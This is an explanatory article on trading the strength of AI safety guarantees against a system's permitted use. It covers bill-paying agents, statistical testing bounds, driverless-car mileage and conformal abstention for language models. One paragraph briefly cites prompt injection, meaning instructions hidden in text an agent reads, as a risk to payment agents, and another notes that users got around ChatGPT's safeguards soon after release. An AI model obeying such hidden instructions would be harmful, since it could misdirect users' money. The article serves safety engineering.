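# Trading the strength of an AI safety guarantee against what the system is allowed to do

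## What a safety guarantee says and how it limits use

A safety guarantee for an AI system is a claim that a named harm stays below a stated rate, with a stated level of confidence, under stated conditions and assumptions. A developer can usually strengthen the guarantee by having the system answer fewer questions, accept fewer kinds of input, take fewer actions, or work in fewer places for fewer people, but these limits also make the system less useful. Somebody has to decide how much use to give up for a stronger guarantee, whether the system is a driverless car, medical software, a chatbot or an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks for a person by operating other software).

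In a small example of this trade-off, the Indian payments company Cashfree launched a prepaid wallet in November 2026 that a personal AI agent can pay from. The user loads money and sets a budget and spending rules. For now, agents may use the wallet only for household bills, according to Business Standard's *Cashfree launches wallet that lets AI agents make payments for users* (2026), while Cashfree tests payments for travel, food, groceries and online shopping.

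Suppose a developer tests a bill-paying assistant on 10,000 past bills with known correct payments. A payment counts as wrong if it goes to the wrong account, is for the wrong amount, or settles a bill the user has already paid. The figures below are illustrative and are not based on Cashfree's record.

| Setting | Bills the assistant pays by itself | Wrong payments | Share of its payments that are wrong | Upper bound at 95% confidence |
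|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays every bill | 10,000 | 120 | 1.2% | 1.4% |
| Pays only payees the user has paid before | 8,000 | 32 | 0.4% | 0.54% |
| Also requires an amount within 20% of the last bill | 6,000 | 6 | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Asks the user to approve every payment | 0 | 0 | – | – |

Each added restriction lets the developer promise a lower rate of wrong payments but leaves more bills for the user to pay. People might still want the product in the bottom row. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a wallet that requires a security check for every purchase, so the agent can shop but cannot complete the payment alone.

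### The five parts of a guarantee

Written out in full, the guarantee for the third setting would run like this:

> With 95% confidence, at most 0.2% of the household bill payments that the assistant makes by itself are wrong. This applies to bills from payees the user has paid before, for amounts within 20% of the last bill, and assumes that future bills resemble those in the test.

A safety guarantee starts with naming the harm it should prevent, and it is easy to name the wrong one. Makhana Mornings' *Cashfree’s AI bill payments* (2026) describes a hypothetical user who authorises one electricity payment of up to ₹2,000 by Friday. Paying a ₹1,850 bill for somebody else's meter would fit the limits on amount, number of payments and deadline. A spending cap limits how much the user can lose, but it does not guarantee that the money goes to the right place. Fortune (2026) lists overspending,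 buying the wrong item and disputes over whether the customer authorised the purchase as separate worries for banks and retailers. Each would need its own guarantee.

The conditions are the circumstances in which the claim applies, and they can matter more than the choice of system. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) tested eight language models on simulated finance tasks under three "intent" settings. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, broke a position limit in 94% of the cases where it acted under one setting and in none under another.

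The harm bound is the highest rate of the named harm that the guarantee allows, so its meaning depends on the denominator. Six wrong payments are 0.1% of the 6,000 payments the assistant made but 0.06% of the 10,000 bills that came in. The finance benchmark excludes cases where the agent did nothing from its denominator, so a model can't look safe just by doing nothing. An agent that acts in 5 tasks out of 100 and breaks a rule once has a violation rate of 20% on that benchmark, but 1% if all tasks are counted. The total harm allowed also depends on the number of payments. A user with ten bills a month makes 120 payments a year, so a bound of 0.2% allows about one wrong payment every four years. Across a million such users, it allows 240,000 a year.

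The confidence level is how often the testing procedure would give a correct bound if the developer repeated it on fresh data. At 95%, about one test in twenty would produce a bound below the real rate. The 95% applies to the procedure and is not the probability that this particular assistant is safe.

The assumptions are what must be true for the guarantee to hold. Here the main one is that next year's bills will look like last year's. If the electricity company redesigns its bills, that assumption may fail even though the test report hasn't changed.

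### Four ways for a guarantee to be stronger

A safety guarantee can be made stronger by lowering the harm bound, raising the confidence level, widening the conditions it covers, or adding protection against someone who is trying to cause the harm. Making one of these improvements does not automatically bring the others.

With the same evidence, a developer can claim a lower error rate only with less confidence. If an assistant makes six wrong payments in 6,000 test cases, the developer can claim an error rate of at most 0.2% with 95% confidence, or at most 0.24% with 99% confidence. Neither claim is stronger overall. To improve both the bound and the confidence, the developer needs more test cases or a better assistant.

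Extending a guarantee to new conditions requires evidence from those conditions, because a low overall error rate can hide a high one there. Suppose electricity bills are 90% of the total and the assistant gets 0.05% of them wrong, while medical bills are the other 10% and it gets 1.5% of those wrong. The overall error rate is 0.195%, which is within the bound, but a person whose bills are almost all medical faces more than seven times the advertised risk. A separate guarantee for each type of bill is stronger than one for the mixture, and it requires more testing.

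A guarantee about the average error rate, even an accurate one, does not protect against an adversary. If one bill layout in a thousand misleads the assistant, the error rate on ordinary post is 0.1%. But a fraudster who discovers that layout will use it on every fake bill, and the error rate on those bills will be close to 100%. Agents that handle money have to be designed with such attacks in mind. *SoK* (2026), a survey of their security, describes them as vulnerable to prompt injection (instructions hidden in the text that an agent reads) and to strategic manipulation by other agents. The rule about known payees does more against fraud than its effect on the average error rate would suggest. If ordinary software enforces the rule and the payee list is sound, no money reaches the fraudster's new account, however badly the assistant misreads the bill.

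### What the developer can give up

The most fine-grained way to limit a system's use is to withhold individual answers, which researchers call abstention. The system declines cases that look doubtful and either drops them or passes them to a person. This requires a score for how doubtful each case is and a cut-off for declining. Conformal methods, for instance, set the cut-off using labelled examples held back from training.

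A developer can also limit the kinds of input the system accepts. The assistant might read only bills downloaded from a utility's site and refuse photographs and forwarded emails. In image recognition, the limit can be a number called the certified radius. Changes to an input within this radius provably leave the system's output the same.

The usual approach for agents is to restrict what they can do. When Visa and OpenAI announced their payments partnership in June 2026, Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) reported that users could set spending caps, merchant restrictions and approval requirements. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends sorting actions by risk, letting the agent make low-value payments for pre-approved purposes and involving a person when the counterparty is new or the amount is unusual.

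Finally, the developer can restrict places and users, which together with tasks, tools and conditions make up a system's deployment envelope. OpenAI first offered ChatGPT Wallet to Pro subscribers in the United States. It also expects to loosen the restriction on actions, eventually letting users delegate purchases entirely within limits on spending, category or period, according to a company statement quoted by Steele (2026) in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*.

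Someone still has to pay the other 4,000 bills, and people make mistakes too. If users get 3% of the returned bills wrong, the third setting in the table produces 126 wrong payments (6 by the assistant and 120 by users). Letting the assistant pay everything produces 120, and the second setting produces 92, fewer than either. The setting with the strongest guarantee about the assistant can therefore be the worst one for the household, so anyone judging a guarantee should ask what happens to the cases outside it.

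### The curve of harm against acceptance

Replace the rules in the table with a single score between 0 and 1 for how sure the assistant is about each bill, and let it pay only when the score reaches a threshold τ. Out of N bills it accepts N(τ), and H(τ) of those end in a wrong payment. Then

acceptance rate = N(τ) / N

harm rate = H(τ) / N(τ)

Plotting the harm rate against the acceptance rate as τ rises from 0 to 1 gives a curve. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) credits this curve to El-Yaniv and Wiener, who described it in 2010 for classifiers that can decline to predict. Most papers call the acceptance rate "coverage" and the harm rate "selective risk". *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) defines both terms this way, but with errors in place of harms.

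An operating point is the chosen setting of a system, which determines both how strong the guarantee is and how much the system may do. It is one point on the curve relating the two. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), which studies abstention in scientific reasoning, builds its curve from such points, one for each threshold.

A developer can fix the acceptance rate and measure the resulting harm, or fix the guarantee and let that limit use. *Knowing When Not to Answer* takes the first approach, reporting the error rate when the system answers 80% and 90% of cases. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), which applies the method to identifying molecules, takes the second. It gives an algorithm a target error rate and a permitted chance of exceeding it, and the algorithm returns a threshold, which determines the acceptance rate. For a serious harm, the second approach seems more natural,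 since the tolerable rate of harm should not depend on how good the product is.

*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) calls the area under the curve, where smaller is better, a popular summary of the whole curve. The area is of limited help to a developer who will run the system at one point on the curve, because two systems with equal areas can differ a great deal at a harm rate of 0.1%.

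### Moving along the curve and shifting it

Changing the threshold moves the system along its curve. This is quick and needs no new technology, but a stronger guarantee means declining more cases. It works only to the extent that the score identifies the cases the system would get wrong. If the score were random, the assistant in the first row could decline half its bills and still get 1.2% of the rest wrong. With a perfect score, it would decline exactly the 120 bills it was going to get wrong, pay the other 98.8%, and cause no harm. The rules in the table declined 40% of the bills and still let six wrong payments through, so the assistant would have paid most of the declined bills correctly.

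Shifting the curve means getting a lower harm rate at the same acceptance rate, or more acceptance at the same harm rate. *When should we trust the annotation?* attributes the area under the curve to the model's base error rate and how well the score ranks cases. A developer can work on either. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) tests the ranking by training a second model to predict the first one's mistakes. If the second model predicts them much better than the first model's own stated uncertainty does, the score is ranking cases badly, and a better ranking would let the system accept more cases at the same harm rate.

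More evidence also shifts a different curve, the bound on the harm rate that the tests can support at each setting. It doesn't change the assistant's real harm rate, which nobody knows exactly. Suppose a test ten times as large finds 60 wrong payments in 60,000 at the third setting. The observed rate is still 0.1%, but the bound at 95% confidence drops from 0.2% to about 0.12%. The developer can publish the tighter bound, or keep the old promise and let the assistant pay some of the bills that it used to return.

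A very strict threshold can weaken the guarantee because it leaves few accepted cases to learn from. If the assistant pays only 200 of the test bills and gets every one right, the data support an upper bound of 1.5% on its error rate. That is weaker than the 0.2% bound for the looser setting, even though the stricter setting is very likely safer. *Explicit Abstention Knobs* advises against interpreting error rates when the system accepts fewer than 50 cases.

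### Proofs, statistical bounds and test results

A guarantee also needs grounds, such as a proof, which covers every case that fits its assumptions, including cases that nobody has tried. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda drawn up by an international group of experts, describes formal verification as giving a 100% guarantee "given specified assumptions". The guarantee therefore depends on whether those assumptions hold. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) makes the assumptions an explicit component of the guarantee, a "world model" that describes how the system's outputs affect the world, and shows how doubt about that model reduces confidence in a proof. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, we should have a confidence of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ in a proof about n steps. With ε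 at 0.1%, that is about 90% for a task of 100 steps and 37% for one of 1,000. Here too, the guarantee is stronger when the system is allowed to do less in one go.

A statistical bound infers a rate from a sample, as in the table. It allows for some harm and some chance of error, and it depends on the sample resembling future use. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a car that drives a million miles without a test driver stepping in, from which one may conclude that its failure rate is "probably" below one in a million miles. The confidence level is about 63%, because a car that averages one failure per million miles still has a 37% chance of driving that far without one. They add that the inference may no longer hold if human drivers become more aggressive around driverless cars.

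A test result on its own shows only what happened in the cases tried. The same 10,000 bills support a statistical bound if the developer drew them at random from the kind of bills the assistant will handle, but they are only a test result if the developer picked them by hand. Red-teaming, or trying to break a system on purpose, usually produces only test results too. It can prove that a weakness exists, but testers who find none may have missed one. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months and that users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. They rank verification methods from 0 to 10, with ad hoc tests near the bottom and proofs short enough for a person to check at the top. They argue that tests alone cannot support high confidence.

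That ranking holds only for guarantees of the same claim, and in practice the claims differ. A developer may be able to prove that the wallet's software never pays out more than its balance, but that proof would not cover the case of the wrong meter. A statistical bound can describe how reliably the assistant reads bills, while the best evidence that it resists fraud may be a red team's failed attempts to defraud it. The Singapore Consensus concluded in 2025 that existing methods could not give strong assurances about how frontier systems (the most capable general-purpose models) behave, but it saw room for proofs about the software that surrounds and contains them. Restrictions such as a spending cap or a list of permitted payees are part of that surrounding software, so a developer who adds one can sometimes replace a claim about the model, which only testing can support, with a claim about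 ordinary code that can be proved.

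## Counting the evidence that a guarantee needs

The number of tests a guarantee needs depends on its harm bound and confidence level. The arithmetic is simplest when the tests find no failures.

Suppose the bill-paying assistant gets a share p of its payments wrong, and the developer tests it on n bills drawn at random. Each payment is right with probability 1 − p. If the bills are independent, the assistant gets all n right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and a worse assistant has an even smaller chance. So the developer picks n large enough that

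(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ δ, which means n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − p)

An assistant with an error rate of p or more then has at most a δ chance of completing the test without an error. If it makes no errors, we can therefore claim with confidence 1 − δ that its error rate is below p.

| Harm bound | Confidence level | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 95% | 2,995 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 4,603 |
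| 0.1% | 99.9% | 6,905 |
| One in a million | 95% | about 3 million |

Lowering the harm bound takes many more extra trials than raising confidence. For a small harm bound p, the number of trials n is close to ln(1/δ)/p, where δ is the allowed chance of a misleading pass, so n grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ. Raising confidence from 95% to 99.9% makes a misleading pass fifty times less likely and takes 2.3 times as many trials, while cutting the harm bound by a factor of fifty takes fifty times as many.

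A system that only just meets the bound will nearly always fail the test. An assistant with a true error rate of 0.05%, half the bound, has a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 bills without a mistake. Even at 0.01%, the chance is only 74%.

### When a test turns up a failure

The exact binomial bound, which the statisticians Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, allows for failures. After k failures in n trials, the upper bound is the value of p at which a system would have only a δ chance of k or fewer failures. For one failure, that means solving

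(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = δ

where the first term is the chance of no failures and the second is the chance of exactly one. One wrong payment in 2,995 raises the 95% bound from 0.1% to 0.16%. A test that allows for one failure and still supports 0.1% needs 4,742 trials. With two failures it needs about 6,300, and with ten about 17,000.

A good system is more likely to pass the longer tests. The assistant with a true error rate of 0.05% has about a 76% chance of passing the 17,000-bill test, which allows up to ten mistakes.

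The developer has to choose the number of permitted failures before starting. Suppose the plan was to see 2,995 payments without an error, but one went wrong and the developer continued to 4,742 payments with no further errors. An assistant with an error rate of exactly 0.1% has a 7.6% chance of passing under that policy, so the real confidence level is about 92% instead of the intended 95%.

### How many miles a driverless car has to drive

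*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied this arithmetic to cars, treating each mile as a trial. The death rate on American roads in 2013 was 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse than human drivers, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far. Google's test fleet had covered about 1.3 million miles at the time.

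That calculation is the easy case because it assumes that nobody dies. Kalra and Paddock also worked out how many miles it would take to measure the fatality rate to within 20%, and how many to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% improvement over human drivers if it is real.

| What the miles should show, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if no failures occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
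| The rate to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| 20% safer than human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

If self-driving cars were only 5% safer than human drivers, demonstrating that difference in death rates would take 215 billion miles of driving. The human death rate used for comparison has also changed over time, and was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994.

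Ten years later, Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, is close to the smallest figure for deaths, 275 million miles. It had reported 271 million driverless miles by September 2026, according to *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026). It adds about 50 million every quarter, according to *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (El Español, 2026), so the last four million take about a week. But 275 million miles are enough only if they include no deaths. With one death, the exact bound requires 435 million miles, which would take about ten more months of driving. At the same pace, 11 billion miles would take more than fifty years.

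There is already plenty of data on more common harms. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) quotes the company as counting 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. An 82% reduction and 841 fewer crashes imply about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,025. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, 185 events are enough to estimate a rate to within about 14%. The comparison still depends on how Waymo estimated the human figure, and Loupia advises reading the results in light of the method. A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found a lower crash rate for Waymo over roughly 50 million miles, with 1.28 crashes per million miles compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

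### Failure rates too low to test

Road deaths are common by the standards of aviation, where critical equipment is often required to have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, did not think this excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure from that equipment alone, and each aircraft has many other critical systems.

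Showing that software meets the requirement is difficult. In the same year, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its mean time to failure is about 10 billion hours, so seeing a single failure would take on average 1.14 million years with one copy on test, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

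Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also examined two ways to reduce the testing needed. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, meeting the requirement would mean removing 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini saw the same diminishing returns in a command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew almost twelvefold while the mean time to failure grew less than fourfold. Testers tend to find the frequent faults first, so each later fix takes longer and improves reliability less.

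The other shortcut is redundancy. Three teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two versions fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But Knight and Leveson, whose experiment Butler and Finelli describe, ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than expected under independence, because some inputs are hard for every team. Testers also can't check independence at the level that matters. If two versions failed together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably not reveal it, yet the system could be hundreds of times less reliable than calculated.

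Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a Bayesian route, in which the assessor starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it on the test results. For an assessor who starts with no knowledge, the chance that a system runs for another t hours after t₀ hours without failure is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

So after a thousand clean hours there is an even chance of a thousand more. An assessor who wants even odds of a million hours, but can test for only a thousand, has to more or less believe before testing that the system will last a million. A good record with earlier projects does not justify that belief either. If a method has produced a sufficiently reliable system ten times out of ten, and the assessor knew nothing about the method beforehand, the chance that it works the eleventh time is 11/12, or 92%.

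### Replies to the limits of testing

Butler and Finelli showed that the limit is less severe for systems that act rarely. If each test takes a tenth of a second, meeting their aviation requirement takes 1.14 million years of testing for a system that handles ten inputs a second, 1.3 years for one that handles an input a day, and 16 days for one that handles an input a month. They set this aside because nobody can slow a flight-control computer down to one input a day, but people deploying an agent can often limit how often it acts. To promise a user at most a 1% chance of any wrong payment in a year, the developer needs about 36,000 clean trials if the assistant makes ten payments a month, but about 3,600 if it makes one.

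Computers have also made testing easier. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accepted that engineers could now simulate very long tests, though it is then uncertain whether the simulator and the check on what counts as a right answer are correct. They also objected to readers who credited them with a fixed numerical limit on what testing can support, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. The limit depends on the system, the evidence and the confidence wanted. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argued that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but probably not in every case.

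A more ambitious reply is to count what engineers knew before the test began. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, revisited the RAND calculation with conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor doesn't have to state a complete set of prior beliefs, only a confidence θ that the car meets some engineering goal ε. The method then takes the least favourable beliefs that fit that statement. With no deaths, the worst case is that the car either just meets the goal or is just worse than the claimed rate p. For 95% confidence the fleet then needs

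n = ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (p − ε)

miles, where 19 is the odds that correspond to 95%. Let p be the human death rate and ε a rate a hundred times lower. An assessor who is 90% confident of the goal needs 69 million miles instead of RAND's 275 million. One who is only 10% confident needs 476 million.

Being 90% sure that a car is a hundred times safer than a human driver is a strong belief to hold before testing it on public roads, and a single death can undermine it. For a stricter claim of about 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, the same formula gives 186 million miles without a death at 90% prior confidence. After one death, Zhao and colleagues calculate that 3.9 billion miles are needed, whereas the exact binomial bound is about 1.15 billion. A car that comfortably met the goal would hardly ever kill anyone, so a death greatly raises the probability that this car falls short. One of the co-authors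 still held in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list post of December 2025, that strong claims remain hard to prove and depend heavily on prior confidence.

That confidence could come from proof. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a simple safety subsystem might provide it, for example one that stops the car. Engineers can verify such a subsystem by conventional methods because it does not rely on machine learning. Littlewood and Strigini would express this evidence as a probability that a component has no faults at all. If that probability is 99%, the chance that the component's software ever fails is at most 1%, however long it runs. A bound on the failure rate, by contrast, allows the chance of at least one failure to grow with every hour of use. But they complained that nobody collects figures on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false, so the 99% would have to come largely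 from judgement.

### Narrowing the conditions

Restricting a system makes each test more relevant. Suppose a developer can run 3,000 tests and spreads them evenly over ten kinds of bill. If the assistant passes them all, the bound on its failure rate is 0.1% for the mixture but 1% for any one kind, which gets only 300 tests. A developer who limits the assistant to electricity bills can spend all 3,000 tests on them and promise a bound of 0.1% for each customer's electricity bills. A restricted setting may also justify a less demanding target. Zhao and colleagues mention farm and industrial vehicles, for which a bound of one failure per 1,000 miles might be enough. Their method can support that bound with fewer than 1,000 miles driven without a failure.

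The count is not evidence about untested conditions without some further argument. Littlewood and Strigini stress that software has a reliability only in a particular environment, and that nobody knew how to convert a figure from one environment to another. Carscoops reports in *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) that Austin was an exception to Waymo's good results in the insurance institute's study.

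Zhao and colleagues calculate how many more miles such a move requires. In their example, a car has driven 69 million clean miles in one city, enough for the 95% claim there, and the company wants to make the same claim in another. If the assessor is certain that the second city is no more dangerous for the car, the company needs no more miles. If the assessor is 99% sure, it needs about 19 million more, and at 80% about 170 million, which is more than it needed in the first city. The same figures apply to a new version of the software in the old city. Fleet totals such as Waymo's combine miles from different cities and successive software versions, so they are weaker evidence about today's car on a given street than they appear.

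### Correlated trials and severe harms

All these counts assume that trials are independent, and real failures often come in clusters. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, model this with a second number, λ, the probability that one failure follows another. The chance of a clean test becomes

(1 − p) × [1 − (1 − λ)p/(1 − p)]ⁿ⁻¹

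When λ equals p, the trials are independent and the chance of passing all n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. When λ is 1, the chance is 1 − p, so n tests provide no more evidence than one. Values in between can still weaken the evidence considerably. With p at 0.1% and λ at 0.9, a system has a 74% chance of passing 2,995 tests, compared with 5% if the trials were independent. The developer would need about 30,000 tests without a failure to support the original claim.

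Errors in reading bills are likely to cluster by layout, because a utility uses the same layout for all its customers. If 3,000 test bills come from 30 equally common layouts, and the assistant reads each layout either always correctly or always wrongly, the developer has effectively run only 30 trials. If the test finds no errors, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence only that the assistant misreads fewer than about 9.5% of layouts.

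Counting failures also treats them all as equally bad. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied a safety monitor that can fail by braking unnecessarily or by missing a real danger. They found that logs recording the monitor's failures without their type can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when the assessor tries to use the logs cautiously.

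A clean test may put only a very loose bound on the expected loss from a rare and severe harm. Three thousand clean payments bound the error rate at 0.1%. If an error costs at most ₹2,000, the expected loss is at most ₹2 per payment. If an error could empty an account of ₹1,000,000, the same test bounds the expected loss only at ₹1,000 per payment, and lowering that bound to ₹2 by testing alone would take about 1.5 million clean payments. A spending cap of ₹2,000, enforced by ordinary software, lowers it to ₹2 without another test.

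## Letting a model decline to answer

A developer who cannot make the assistant more accurate can still prevent some of its errors by having it decline the bills it is most likely to get wrong. Engineers call this the reject option. In 1970 C. K. Chow worked out the best rule for a recognition system that has the probability of each possible answer. The system should decline whenever the probability of its most likely answer falls below a threshold, which depends on the penalties for an error and a rejection. Few real systems have those probabilities, and the penalties can be hard to set. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of assigning a penalty to disengaging a car's autopilot. Their method lets the user set a target error rate instead. *I-CALM* (2026) returns to explicit penalties and states in a language model's prompt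 what it gains or loses by answering and by declining.

Geifman and El-Yaniv's selective classifier is a trained model paired with a rule for when to decline. To find the rule, they try a series of thresholds on labelled examples and compute the exact binomial bound on the error rate among the examples each threshold accepts. They tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a network that got about 6.5% of them wrong. With a guarantee of at most 5% error, at 99.9% confidence, the network classified 96% of the test photographs. It classified 85% when the limit was 2% and 79% when the limit was 1%. Lowering the limit by a percentage point meant declining more photographs when the limit was already low.

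### Conformal risk control, step by step

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began developing in the late 1990s, produces a set of possible answers instead of a single one. If a developer has 1,000 labelled cases and wants the set to miss the true answer at most 10% of the time, they score how badly the true answer fits the model's prediction in each case and take the 901st smallest score as the cut-off. For a new case, the set contains every answer that scores at or below the cut-off. The probability that the set contains the true answer, known as coverage, is then guaranteed to be at least 90%.

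Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended the method from missed answers to any bounded loss that never rises as the system becomes more cautious. Wrong payments by an assistant that may decline are such a loss. The procedure has four steps:

1. Score each bill for how sure the assistant is about it.
2. Hold out n bills with known correct payments. These are the calibration set.
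3. For each threshold, count the harmful acceptances H, meaning the calibration bills that the assistant would pay wrongly.
4. Choose the loosest threshold for which (H + 1)/(n + 1) is at most α, the harm bound.

The chance that the assistant pays the next bill and gets it wrong is then at most α.

This works because the next bill, once shuffled in with the n calibration bills, is equally likely to be any of the n + 1. If at most a share α of them would end in a wrong payment, the next bill has at most an α chance of doing so. Its outcome isn't known yet, so the rule counts it as a wrong payment, which adds the extra 1. This can only make the threshold stricter, and a stricter threshold never adds a wrong payment.

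The argument relies on exchangeability, the assumption that shuffling calibration cases and future cases together would not change their joint distribution. This is a precise form of the earlier assumption that future bills resemble those in the test. The argument holds regardless of how good the assistant or its score is.

Here is an invented example with 1,000 calibration bills, 12 of which the assistant would get wrong if it paid them all.

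| Harm bound α | Wrong payments allowed | Loosest threshold that qualifies | Bills the assistant pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 19 | 0 | 100% |
| 1% | 9 | 0.60 | 95% |
| 0.5% | 4 | 0.80 | 82% |
| 0.1% | 0 | 0.96 | 40% |
| 0.05% | No number qualifies | None | 0% |

At α = 0.05%, even a threshold with no wrong payments fails, because 1/1,001 is about 0.1%, which is above α. The rule then uses its most cautious setting, and the assistant declines everything. To certify any threshold at which the assistant pays bills, the developer needs at least 1/α − 1 calibration cases. That is 99 for a bound of 1%, 999 for 0.1% and 1,999 for 0.05%.

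The rule leaves little of the allowed risk unused. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that if scores are finely graded and cases are independent, the true chance of harm is at most 2/(n + 1) below α. In the second row, it therefore lies between 0.8% and 1%. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) gives a way to use some of the unused part.

However, α is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over future bills, so this guarantee has no confidence level. With 1,000 bills, α = 0.1% and finely graded scores, about 37% of calibration sets would give a threshold with a true rate of wrong payments above 0.1%, and about 5% would give a threshold with a rate above 0.3%. A developer who wants the 0.1% bound to hold with 95% confidence needs 2,995 calibration bills without a wrong payment, the same number as in the previous section.

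### The first results for language models

Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, applied this rule to language models that may say "I don't know". To compute the score, they had Google's Gemini Pro answer each question once at its most predictable setting and ten more times with some randomness. They then used the same model to check how many of the ten answers agreed with the first. If too few did, the system declined to answer.

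One of their tests used 4,000 questions about when a person could have gone somewhere, given where others saw them that day. With 3,200 calibration questions, the system declined 12% of test questions at α = 10% and 33% at α = 5%. With a simpler score, the probability that the model assigned to its own answer, the system declined 22% and 61%. At the stricter 5% bound, the better score raised the acceptance rate from 39% to 67% with the same model and the same guarantee.

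At α = 5%, the rule needs at least 19 calibration cases. In their results, the system declined every question with 10 or 15 cases and 36% of questions with 20. A simpler rule, which only keeps the observed error on the calibration set below 5%, let the system answer with 10 cases, but it then answered 7.9% of test questions wrongly.

Someone also has to decide which answers are wrong. When Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues checked 100 answers by hand, they found that a standard measure of word overlap had misclassified 45 of them. They used the language model as the grader instead and tuned it until it misclassified only four. By their calculation, the true error rate could still be five percentage points higher than the measured one, so a target of 5% gives a bound of 10%.

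### "Answered and wrong" and "wrong when answered"

Conformal risk control, as used here, limits the joint error, P(answered and wrong), which is the share of all questions that the system answers wrongly. But a user reading an answer wants to know the conditional error, P(wrong given answered). This is the joint error divided by the acceptance rate, so it can be much larger when the system rarely answers. A system that declines every question has a joint error of zero, so a developer can meet any bound by making the system decline nearly every question.

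The results of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues show how much the two can differ. The last column below is their average joint error divided by their average acceptance rate. TriviaQA is a set of general-knowledge questions.

| Questions and score | α | Answered | Answered and wrong | Wrong when answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily movements, agreement | 5% | 67% | 3.5% | 5% |
| Daily movements, probability | 5% | 39% | 3.8% | 10% |
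| TriviaQA, agreement | 20% | 88% | 14.2% | 16% |
| TriviaQA, agreement | 10% | 35% | 7.1% | 20% |

The joint error is within its bound in every row. On TriviaQA, though, halving α made the system decline most of the questions, with no sign that the answers it did give became more reliable. Their error rate rose from 16% to 20%, which may be chance with about 200 test questions.

Joint error is still the right error to limit for some purposes. A bank that refunds every wrong payment cares about the total number of wrong payments, and joint error is that number per bill received. The assistant's guarantee in the earlier sections instead limits a conditional error, the share of the payments it makes that are wrong.

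The conformal rule cannot be applied directly to conditional error, because its proof requires a loss that never rises as the threshold tightens. Conditional error can rise. For example, if 100 accepted answers include two wrong ones and a stricter threshold removes 50 right ones, the error rate goes from 2% to 4%. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that when the loss can rise, the rule's expected loss may be close to the worst possible.

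Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues make a related criticism of Geifman and El-Yaniv, who search for their threshold by repeatedly halving the range. If the error doesn't fall steadily, this search may never find a threshold that meets the target. The criticism is right, but the reported bound is still valid for whichever threshold the search ends on, so the developer would at least see that the target had been missed.

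### Certifying the error rate among answers

Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, limit the conditional error directly with a method called CIC. For each threshold, they count the accepted calibration answers and the wrong ones among them, then compute the exact binomial bound. They choose the loosest threshold whose bound is below the target. If no threshold qualifies, the method reports that the target is unattainable.

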